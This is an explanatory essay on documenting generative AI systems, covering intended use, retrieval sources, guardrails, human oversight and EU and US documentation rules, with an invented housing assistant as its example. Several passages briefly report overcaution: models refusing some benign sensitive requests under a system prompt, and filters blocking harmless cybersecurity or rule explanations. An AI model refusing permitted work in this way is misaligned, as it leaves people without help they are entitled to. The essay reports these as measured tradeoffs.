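# Documenting Generative AI Systems: Intended Use, Retrieval Sources, Guardrails and Human Oversight

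## The parts of a generative AI system and what a model card leaves out

A generative AI system is a software product that produces text, images or other output on request. It contains at least one model, a trained network that turns an input into an output. Developers add written instructions, a collection of documents to search, filters, a screen for the user and often people who check the work or take it over. The system people use is all of these parts together. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

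System documentation describes what each of these parts is for, how well it works and where it fails. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, usually writes most of it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, has to rely on that documentation and add what only the deployer knows. But much of the documentation that AI companies publish is about the model, and a system's answers can change a great deal while its model stays the same.

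### One question, from the resident to the caseworker

In an invented example, a city housing office runs an assistant on its website that uses 1,200 policy documents to answer residents' questions. It receives 20,000 questions a month. It is allowed to explain the rules but not to decide eligibility, and caseworkers take the questions it does not answer. One resident types, "My daughter turned 18 in March and has a part-time job. Do I have to report her wages?"

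The web page already affects the answer. If the page sends only the latest message, the model has no way to identify "she" in a follow-up such as "and if she's a student?" If it sends the whole conversation, the same model can answer.

The next part is an input filter, which is a type of guardrail. A guardrail is a component or rule outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training) that blocks, changes or redirects inputs, outputs or actions. The office's filter removes personal data. If someone tightens it to remove ages too, the model will receive a question about a daughter with a part-time job without her age, and may well explain the rule for children.

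The assistant then uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before the model answers. The retrieval collection is everything the assistant can search, here the 1,200 documents. The software has split each document into passages, which it indexes, retrieves and shows to the model. Suppose the search returns the five passages that best match the question. If the income rule changed in July and the collection holds both versions, the ranking determines which one the model gets. Returning ten passages instead of five, splitting the documents differently or forgetting to index the July version can also change the answer.

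The system now combines the system prompt, the passages and the question into the model's input. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The office's system prompt instructs the model to explain rules, to rely on the passages and never to state that a household qualifies. Without that last instruction, the same model with the same passages may tell the resident that her household still qualifies.

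Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of how much a system prompt can affect a model's behavior. In one set of tests, another Claude model played users in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, following profiles that Anthropic's policy experts had written. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% (± 14 points) of conversations through the programming interface with no system prompt, and in 94% (± 7 points) on claude.ai, the company's consumer product, with its default system prompt. The margins are wide, but the two ranges do not overlap. The drawback was a small rise in refusals, from 0% to 0.34%, on single requests that touched on sensitive subjects but were fine to answer. A business that builds its own product on the programming interface cannot quote the 94% as a result for that product,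 because Anthropic measured it on claude.ai.

The model produces text only after all this, and its weights alone do not determine the output. Developers also set how much randomness goes into the choice of words and how long an answer may be. Some products contain several models and a router that picks one for each request. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from The AI Research Center, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as such a product at its launch in August 2025, with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and smaller fallback models. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question could therefore get answers from different models.

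An output filter checks the draft before it reaches the resident. If any sentence announces a decision on eligibility, the office's filter replaces the whole answer with an offer to contact a caseworker. A loose setting lets "your household still qualifies" through, while a strict one also blocks acceptable explanations of a rule, such as "households below the limit qualify". Anthropic faces the same tradeoff in its commercial models. It sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, as two products because their safeguards differ. Fable blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers. Anthropic expects Fable's filters to stop some harmless cybersecurity requests too. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the next version.

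The web page then shows the answer with its citations. The resident can check the rule in a few seconds if the link goes to the exact passage, but she probably won't check it if the link goes to the first page of an 80-page handbook. She would then miss mistakes she could have caught.

The last part of the system is its people. If the assistant declines to answer or the output filter is triggered, the question goes to a caseworker. The answer the resident gets, and how soon, then depends on how many caseworkers are on duty and whether they can see the passages that the search returned. The caseworkers are part of the office's human oversight, the arrangements by which named people can understand, correct, override or stop the system. Answering these questions is only part of that oversight, which also requires someone with the authority to switch the assistant off.

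Not every assistant follows this order. In many, the model writes its own search queries and searches several times before it answers. The parts also affect each other, which is easier to see when the order is fixed. The filter that removes ages makes both the search and the answer worse, because "18" was the most useful word in the query. Testing each part alone would miss this problem, since the filter reliably removes ages and the search works on complete questions. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 studies of how such documentation works in practice. They point out that components may behave differently once combined, which is a reason to document the whole system as well as each part.

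### What model cards were designed to do

The model card, the best-known format for AI documentation, is older than generative AI products. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. At the time, companies were selling models with almost no information about where they worked badly. For instance, commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this became known only after the products were in use.

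The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as groups of people, equipment or surroundings that may affect results), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The main requirement is to report results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for, say, older women. The intended use section also lists out-of-scope uses, which the developer did not design or test the model for, whether or not they are forbidden. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for this entry from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

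Mitchell and colleagues filled in two model cards as examples. The first was for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and the card warns against using the model to detect emotions. The second card compares two versions of a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The early version did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the later version did much better, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that each new release needs an updated card.

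Both models do one narrow task, taking in a photograph or a comment and returning a label or a score. You can learn a fair amount about how such a model will behave inside a product by testing it on a fixed set of examples. You learn much less from testing a general-purpose model this way, because one customer may turn it into a housing assistant and another into a writing tool. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results, makes the related criticism that the original guidance predates general-purpose AI and centres on traditional machine-learning evaluation.

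Even the toxicity card shows a limit of the format. It lists supporting human moderators as the model's intended use and rules out fully automated moderation, but none of the nine sections covers whether a given website has any moderators. Mitchell and colleagues called the list of sections incomplete, invited others to adapt it, and described model cards as one transparency tool among many.

### How system cards followed

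Meta addressed this gap in February 2022. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues gave two reasons why model cards were not enough for the company's products. First, a product that ranks content runs on many models, together with ordinary software and human reviewers, and somebody has to explain how data moves between them. Second, models take other models' outputs as inputs, so one model's faults spread to others. Meta's public announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), uses the company's image classifiers as an example. They all predict what is in a picture, but one product may use that prediction to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts.

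The system card that Procope and colleagues proposed opens with a short description and a diagram of the components. From there, the reader can go to each model's card and to a summary of how the parts without machine learning, including human review, perform. The system card can also contain a walkthrough, which shows step by step what the system does with one real input and may let the reader change the input and see how the result changes. Meta's first card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, and its *System cards* page has since added systems that generate text and images. Meta acknowledged that cards go out of date because its systems change all the time, and that too much detail helps attackers.

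OpenAI used the same name in 2023 for a rather different document, the *GPT-4 System Card*. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it often took "the system level of analysis", meaning that it also considered use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card describes these, but it mainly analyses two versions of one model, an early one and the one that OpenAI launched after further safety training. OpenAI sensibly advised developers who built on GPT-4 to give their users detailed documentation of their own systems' capabilities and limitations, which the GPT-4 card did not provide.

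In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on technology policy, distinguished model cards from system cards in *AI System Disclosures*. A model card gives a model's performance and context, while a system card covers how an entire system, often several models working together, performs a specific task. NTIA found that documentation was less consistent in practice. Google, for example, had published a model card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, but not one for Bard itself. NTIA noted that documents which differ this much are hard to compare, and that readers cannot tell whether a company left something out on purpose or did not know it.

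### What "system card" covers now

The name has not settled since. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas: the company's catastrophic-risk policy, cybersecurity, harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, model welfare and capabilities. Most of the card is about the model, but some of it is about products, such as the results with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic notes which configuration it tested each time. The card for version 5.2, from November 2026, follows much the same plan, to judge by the section-by-section review in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

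OpenAI's cards are similar. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces GPT-5.2 as a "model family". The original GPT-5 card described the whole product, including the router, but according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* its evaluations focused on particular models. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra adds some facts about deployment, including that OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools.

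Samadi (2026) observes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that Google DeepMind often uses the name "model card" for documents that contain a good deal of material on system safety and deployment. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, Microsoft called its equivalent for Copilot products a "transparency note". Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a "hazard-aware system card", which also tracks known safety flaws. Section headings also vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names across the cards it analysed, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them.

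A buyer who wants to know whether a result applies needs more than the title on the first page. They have to look for the configuration of the system that produced the result: the model version, the system prompt, the guardrails and the sources it could search.

### The five things the housing office has to document

The developer's card for the underlying model is still worth having. It may tell the office how often the model invents facts or how well it copes with hostile users. It cannot contain anything about the July income rule, the filter that removes ages or the caseworkers' queue, because these exist only in the office's system. The documentation of the assistant has to supply five things:

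- its intended use, which is to explain housing rules to residents, and the uses that fall outside it, above all deciding who is eligible;
- retrieval, meaning what the 1,200 documents are, which versions the assistant can find, and which passages went into a given answer;
- the guardrails on the way in and on the way out, with the harmless questions they stop as well as the harmful ones they miss;
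- uncertainty, including when the assistant abstains (declines to answer because it lacks sufficient grounds) and how often it answers wrongly when it should have abstained;
- human oversight: which caseworkers take over, what they can see, and who can correct the assistant or shut it down.

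## Who needs the documentation and what laws and buyers require

The housing office's documentation will have several kinds of reader, each with a different task. Someone in procurement has to choose an assistant, and a colleague then has to set it up. A resident who asks it a question has to decide whether to act on the answer. If a wrong answer leads her not to report her daughter's wages and she later gets a demand for repayment, she has to work out how to appeal. An auditor may want to check the whole system.

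No single document suits all these people. A resident on her phone won't open a technical file of several hundred pages, and an auditor can do little with a two-line notice. It makes more sense to split the information up by reader:

| Reader and decision | Document | What the reader needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer: is this product worth considering for our purpose? | Public card | Intended and out-of-scope uses, test results with the configuration behind them, known limits |
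| Deployer: how do we set it up and run it? | Instructions for use | Settings, expected accuracy, conditions that lower it, what staff have to supervise |
| User: can I act on this answer? | Notice in the interface | That this is an AI system, what it cannot decide, where the answer came from, how to reach a person |
| Auditor or regulator: do the provider's statements hold up, and does the system meet the law? | Technical file | Design choices, dated test reports, risk analysis, history of changes |
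| Affected person: what went wrong in my case? | Response record | The question, the passages retrieved, the system version and the answer |

The response record is the stored log of what went into one response. A provider can correct a card or a set of instructions later, but nobody can reliably reconstruct a record that the system never stored.

The same fact often belongs in several of these documents. The income rule that changed in July is an example. The office's instructions for use should state how soon a new document becomes searchable. The notice can show the resident the date of the document used for her answer, and the response record shows which version the assistant found.

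### What each company is in a position to know

Suppose a software company, called an integrator, built the office's assistant on top of a commercial model. The model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model but has never seen the 1,200 policy documents. The integrator wrote the system prompt, chose the search settings and configured the filters, but it has to rely on the developer's account of the training data. The office knows which documents are out of date, how many caseworkers are on duty and what residents complain about, but it may not know which version of the model answered a question last Tuesday unless the integrator tells it.

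The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues purchasing guidance to federal agencies. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), notes that agencies often get language models through resellers or as part of a larger software product. Vendors closer to the original developer can usually disclose more. How much a reseller can disclose depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

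The EU's AI Act gives integrators some help through its rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires developers of these models to give integrators documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must enable integrators to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties, though developers may still protect trade secrets. Developers must also publish a summary of the model's training content and, on request, give the authorities a fuller file on how they trained and tested it.

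A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, does not have to write the documentation for integrators or the file for the authorities, unless the Act classes the model as posing "systemic risk". An integrator that picks a smaller open model may therefore have to do much of the testing itself.

An integrator that believes a developer has broken these rules can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, integrators that fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, become the model's provider only in exceptional cases. They are still responsible for the system they build with it.

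Article 53 gives companies that build systems a right to documentation. A housing office that buys a finished assistant gets only public information directly from the model's developer. It has a legal right to instructions for use only if the assistant is high-risk. For anything else, it has to rely on the contract.

The office would take on a provider's duties if it commissioned an assistant and launched it under its own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a public authority can be a provider even when someone else does the development work. As a provider, the office could ask the model's developer for the integrator's documentation. It should settle whether it is the provider before signing the contract, because the answer determines who owes which documents.

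### Which generative systems are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a safety component in a product, such as a lift, toy or vehicle, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also be a system for one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III.

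Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within these areas count as high-risk, regardless of whether the system generates text or how capable its model is. A product that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a general writing assistant built on the same model normally is not.

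The use that matters most to a housing office is deciding who gets essential public benefits and services. A system is on the list if a public authority is meant to use it to evaluate people's eligibility, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it released for consultation in May, count both housing benefits and social housing. They include several examples close to the office's work:

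| What the system does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Evaluates applicants for social housing by income, household size, urgency and so on | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application | High-risk |
| Gives a case handler facts, such as the applicant's age, for the case handler to review | Exempt |
| Translates applications written in a foreign language | Exempt |
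| Recommends which case handler should assess an application | Outside the listed use |

The two chatbots in the table could run on the same model. The first is high-risk because its legal answers are specific to the case and influence the decision. The second only passes on existing facts. A tool that gives a case handler general references to the relevant law could also be exempt if it does not analyse the case.

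An exempt system has a purpose on the list but plays only a minor part in the decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the case;
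- it prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system can't be exempt from the high-risk rules if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. But Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, points out that those who decide they do must document their assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database, and that authorities can ask for the assessment.

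The European Commission states explicitly in its draft that adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, and it treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems anyway. Splitting the system into components doesn't change its category either. If one component summarises a resident's circumstances and another uses the summary to suggest a decision, the Commission treats them as a single system.

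By this reasoning, the housing assistant is probably not high-risk, because it explains rules to residents and its instructions forbid it to say whether a household qualifies. But the classification depends on how people use it. If the office invited caseworkers to ask the assistant about applications they were handling, it would closely resemble the high-risk chatbot in the table.

It also depends on the documentation, because the draft equates a system's intended use with the purpose the provider has defined. This makes the statement of intended use legally important and gives providers a reason to describe their products modestly. An auditor should therefore compare the statement with the answers the assistant gives. The draft's examples may still change, and such guidelines are not binding in the way the Act is.

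### What goes into the technical file

*Article 11* in the European Commission's text requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before putting the system on the market or into service, and then to keep it up to date. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that assess whether products meet EU law. A deployer that wants to read the test reports has to negotiate for them.

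*Annex IV*, also in the European Commission's text, lists nine items for the file:

1. A general description, with the intended purpose, the version, connections to other software, the user interface and the instructions for use.
2. The system's parts and how the provider developed them, including third-party models, the main design choices and assumptions, the architecture, the training data, cybersecurity and testing.
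3. How the system works and how people monitor and control it, including its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes.
4. Why the performance metrics suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifetime.
7. The technical standards that the provider applied, or a detailed description of what it did instead.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
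9. The plan for monitoring performance after launch.

The second item, the longest, calls for test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An auditor can use these to check whether the provider tested the version now in use or one from a year earlier. Under the fourth item, if the office measured its assistant by how often residents clicked "helpful", it would have to explain how those clicks showed whether the answers were correct, and would struggle to do so.

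Annex IV does not name system prompts, retrieval collections or guardrails. A conscientious provider can fit them in, because the second item also covers how the software components feed into each other. But the part about data concerns training data, so a provider could complete it without mentioning the 1,200 documents that the assistant's answers come from. Anyone who uses Annex IV as a template for a generative system should add all three explicitly.

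Smaller companies may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. Since July 2026, "small mid-caps" have also had this option. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies that exceed the usual small-business limits but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

### What goes into the instructions for use

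The instructions for use are the deployer's document. *Article 13* in the European Commission's text requires them for every high-risk system and calls for information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". At a minimum, they have to cover:

- who the provider is and how to contact it;
- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, how the provider measured it, and any circumstances that could change it;
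- circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse;
- where relevant, how well the system works for particular groups, what input it needs and how to interpret its output;
- changes that the provider has already planned;
- the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires;
- the hardware, maintenance and updates that the system needs, and its expected lifetime;
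- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs that Article 12 requires.

The entry on accuracy is probably the most useful to a deployer. It would be the right place to warn the housing office that answers get worse when the privacy filter removes ages, or when the collection contains both the old and the new income rule. The office would learn very little about either problem from an accuracy figure alone.

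The technical file and the instructions both contain the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the oversight measures. The file has to show how the provider arrived at these, while the instructions only have to let the deployer act on them. If a provider writes the two documents separately, their figures can easily differ, so an auditor should compare them.

### Which notices people have to see

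Article 50 of the Act applies to many systems that are not high-risk. Its first rule is that providers must design chatbots and other systems that talk directly to people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The European Commission wants this exception read narrowly and expects a clear, accessible notice at the start of the first interaction.

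The housing office shouldn't rely on the exception. Its caseworkers answer some of the questions, so a resident could easily mistake the assistant for a staff member.

The second rule requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Exceptions include source code and tools that only help with standard editing.

Deployers have their own duties to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include public administration and services. If the office turned the assistant's most common answers into a public guide, it would have to label the guide or have a knowledgeable person review its substance, not just its spelling, and take editorial responsibility.

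These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act is binding, but the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not, and the accompanying code of practice is voluntary.

The chatbot rule in Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but not how reliable it is. A resident deciding whether to report her daughter's wages needs to know more. A better notice for the housing assistant would be: "This is an AI assistant. It can explain housing rules but cannot decide whether you qualify. Check the linked document before you act, or ask a caseworker."

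### When the high-risk rules start, and what is missing

Articles 11 and 13 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

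Systems already on the market before these dates do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Providers will need a good record of changes to prove that they qualify for this exemption. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management for AI system providers, in October 2026. The rest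 were still in development.

A provider starting its technical file now therefore has few standards to cite under the seventh item of Annex IV. It has to describe in detail how it meets the requirements, which means more work for the provider and for whoever assesses the file. There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and by October the Commission had not requested any. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do.

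### What US federal agencies have to ask for

The US government has taken a different approach and uses its power as a customer. Memorandum M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025, implements an executive order that President Trump signed under the title "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies need documentation from vendors to judge whether this is the case, so Vought lists four things that every request for bids has to ask for:

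1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
2. a model card, system card or data card, or some combination of them;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
4. a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the two principles.

This standard is minimal. A vendor can meet the second requirement with a model card alone, and according to the memorandum, few vendors produce all three types. An agency could receive everything on the list and still know nothing about the product's system prompt or filters.

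Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it, and the memorandum suggests that products for the public might. The additional items are much closer to documentation of a whole system. They include:

- the system prompts, especially what they tell the model to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory;
- the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict;
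- the results and methods of the vendor's tests for bias and accuracy;
- features that make the model cite its sources;
- changes by a vendor that did not develop the model, such as its own filters, system prompts or fine-tuning.

The last item is particularly useful because it covers the integrator's work that the developer's card leaves out. But the list does not cover which documents a product can search or who supervises it. Any further request is supposed to relate to the two principles, and agencies should, where possible, avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

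The memorandum advises agencies to make meeting these requests a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It does not apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### What state laws require of frontier developers

California and New York regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A published framework can show a buyer how a developer handles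 severe risks, but it will not help much with choosing a housing assistant.

### The housing office's documents

Suppose the office is in the EU and buys the assistant from an integrator that sells it under its own name. If the assistant is not high-risk, the rules above require few documents from either of them. The office still needs all five, and should ask for most of them before it signs the contract:

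- **Public card.** The integrator should supply one for the assistant as well as passing on the developer's card for the model. The office can then check whether the tests used a configuration like its own.
- **Instructions for use.** The office can put the contents of Article 13 into the contract as a checklist. It should add the system prompt, the filters and the search settings, and then write its own pages on documents and caseworkers.
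- **Notice in the interface.** The integrator has to build in the AI notice. The office knows what else residents need to hear and should supply the rest of the text.
- **Technical file.** No law requires a full one here. A short file with the signed test reports, the history of changes and the reasons for not classing the assistant as high-risk would still give an auditor something to check.
- **Response record.** The integrator has to switch this on before the first resident asks a question, and the contract should guarantee that the office can retrieve a record when someone appeals.

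A U.S. city would be in much the same position. M-26-04 binds only federal agencies, but a city is free to copy the longer list of questions into its own call for bids.

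## Stating what the system is for and what it is not designed to do

The public card and the instructions for use both need to state what the housing assistant is for. Suppose the integrator's first draft reads, "The assistant helps residents with housing questions. It may make mistakes, so do not rely on it for important decisions." Neither sentence is false, but a buyer couldn't tell from them whether the product would suit another office, and an auditor would struggle to name an answer that contradicts them. The draft doesn't make clear, for example, whether a parking permit is a housing question. Since most decisions about a person's home are important, the second sentence also seems to rule out the main reason residents would use the assistant.

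A good use statement lets someone who has never seen the system tell which real questions the system should answer and which it should not.

### Six things to put in the statement

The details about the housing assistant below are invented.

1. The user. "Residents" could include landlords, advice workers or caseworkers who live in the city. The office means members of the public who use its website without logging in. It leaves out caseworkers on purpose, to keep the assistant out of the EU's high-risk category.
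2. The task. "Helps with" is too vague to test. "Explains the published rules on rent, income reporting and waiting lists" is narrow enough for someone to point to an answer that falls outside it.
3. The setting. The assistant runs on the office's website day and night, but caseworkers are on duty only during office hours. A question that it passes on at 10 p.m. waits until morning.
4. The languages. The office supports English and Spanish. The underlying model can write in many more, so a resident who types in Polish will get a fluent answer, and nobody at the office will know whether it is right.
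5. The decision that the answer feeds into. For the resident with the working daughter, this is whether to report the wages. The entry is easy to forget because the decision happens outside the software, but it determines how accurate the answers have to be.
6. The test conditions. Besides the configuration that produced the results, these include the date and the origin of the test questions. Good results on questions that staff made up may not carry over to what residents type on their phones.

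A simple way to check a draft is to give it to two caseworkers with 50 questions from residents and ask each to mark the questions the assistant should answer. If they often disagree, the wording is probably too vague. The 100-token limit in Mitchell and colleagues' sample warning would easily pass this check because anyone can count tokens.

### Four kinds of exclusion

Exclusions are harder to write, because phrases like "not intended for" can mean several things. The 2024 Digital Trends news article *Microsoft* quotes new consumer terms under which Microsoft's AI services were "not designed, intended, or to be used" in place of advice from people. "Not designed" describes the engineering, "not intended" describes Microsoft's plans, and "not to be used" is an instruction to the customer. Readers can't tell from this wording whether Microsoft had tested the services on, say, medical questions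 and got poor results, or had never run such tests.

It helps to keep four kinds of exclusion apart:

- A forbidden use is one that somebody has decided against, however well the system might perform. The office forbids the assistant to decide eligibility because that power belongs to caseworkers, and a perfect test score would not change this.
- For a use that was never tested, nobody knows how well the system performs.
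- For a use that was tested and failed, there is a result, and the documentation should include it.
- Foreseeable misuse, which Article 13 of the AI Act also covers, is what people will probably do whatever the documentation tells them. Because this is a prediction about behaviour, the same use can be both forbidden and foreseeable.

If the office lists Polish as forbidden when it is only untested, nobody will think to test it. Listing a failed use as untested hides a fault the office knows about.

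Each exclusion needs a reason and a note of what enforces it. For the housing assistant, the entries might look like this (all invented):

| Exclusion | Reason | What enforces it | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: deciding or predicting whether a household qualifies | Only caseworkers may decide | System prompt and output filter | A change of policy, whatever the test results |
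| Never tested: questions in Polish | No Polish speaker has checked the answers | Warning only | A test in Polish |
| Tested and failed: questions about joint tenancies | 31 of 50 answers were correct in October 2026 | Input filter that passes them to a caseworker | A fix and a new test |
| Foreseeable misuse: a caseworker pastes in an applicant's file and asks for an opinion | Caseworkers are busy and the assistant is one click away | Staff computers block the chat page | A separate tool for staff, with its own legal assessment |

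The third column matters most to an auditor. A filter checks every message but blocks some acceptable ones and misses some it should block. An access limit, such as Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos only to vetted customers, keeps most people out but does not control what the remaining users do. A contract term gives the provider grounds to suspend a customer, but only if somebody notices the breach. A warning works only if the person who reads it follows it. If a use could lead to someone losing their home and the only entry in that column is "warning only", the office should change the system before refining the wording.

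### Why general-purpose systems are harder to describe

Most of the six items are hard to fill in for a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot. Unlike the housing assistant, which has one task, a general assistant has no single user, task or setting.

In its *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)*, dated 10 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) lists 11 common uses as examples, including research, shopping, practice tests for students and sending email on the user's behalf. Microsoft reports that Copilot performed best in English when it was released and that newer models have improved its language performance, but gives no figures.

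Microsoft defines good performance loosely, as the application working the way "users expect", because two people can look at the same output and disagree about how useful it is. That standard is reasonable for a poem but poor for a question with a right answer, such as whether a deadline has passed, because a user who believes a wrong answer will be as satisfied as one who gets the right answer.

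The part on other uses is only a few sentences long. Microsoft asks users to review content before they act on it and recommends against "certain scenarios", giving illegal activity as the only example.

Companies can prohibit uses broadly or document each deployment narrowly. Broad prohibitions usually go into an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers must not do with a product and what happens if they do. Microsoft's version is the Code of Conduct in its *Copilot Terms of Use*, which took effect on 24 October 2025. It bans seven broad kinds of conduct, with examples such as identifying people by their faces, guessing someone's religion or politics, and making deepfakes of people without their permission (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft may block prompts that break the rules and suspend or permanently close accounts, and users can ask it to reconsider.

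A list like this can serve every customer, and "don't do anything illegal" covers schemes that nobody at Microsoft has thought of. But it contains no information about how well the permitted uses work. Some acceptable use policies are also not clear enough to follow. In its AI terms, quoted by TechRound (2026), Meta tells users not to "rely upon outputs for any purpose or use outputs to inform professional advice", and then names medicine, finance, law and pharmaceuticals. A user can't be sure whether Meta means any purpose at all or only purposes in those four fields.

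A narrow statement for each deployment is much easier to test because it names the users, the task and the documents. But it takes more work, and a small deployer may be tempted to copy somebody else's. It also does little to stop people who set out to misuse the product.

For a system with a known purpose, I expect the narrow statement to be much more useful, with a short list of prohibitions as a backstop.

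A company that sells a general assistant cannot document every use, but it can write a separate statement for each use it advertises. For example, Microsoft's statement for "assist with research" could list the languages, test results and known failures specific to that use.

Microsoft comes close to this on one subject. The Transparency Note states that Copilot does not provide counselling. When classifiers detect signs that a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, Copilot ends the conversation and shows crisis helplines, and an outsider can test whether it does.

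### Copilot's "entertainment purposes only"

The October 2025 terms also contained the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", followed by advice not to rely on Copilot for anything important and to use it at your own risk. Reddit users noticed the line, and by April 2026 it was in the news.

It did not fit the way Microsoft presented the product. In November 2026, Microsoft's page for Copilot described it as "AI built to help you get things done". Even the terms implied that people would use Copilot for practical tasks. They had new sections on shopping and on "Actions", tasks that Copilot carries out for the user. Microsoft also used the terms to ask users to check information before making decisions, which assumes that people use Copilot to make decisions.

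Some of the criticism went too far. TechRound contrasted the line with chief executive Satya Nadella's praise for the accuracy of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product that the consumer terms did not cover unless the app indicated otherwise. Users now have more difficulty telling the two products apart. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) describes how Microsoft began merging the apps in August 2026. Work and personal data stay separate, and the background colour shows which account is active. The Transparency Note covers only people signed in with a personal account, while organisations get a separate "application card", so switching accounts within the app changes which document applies.

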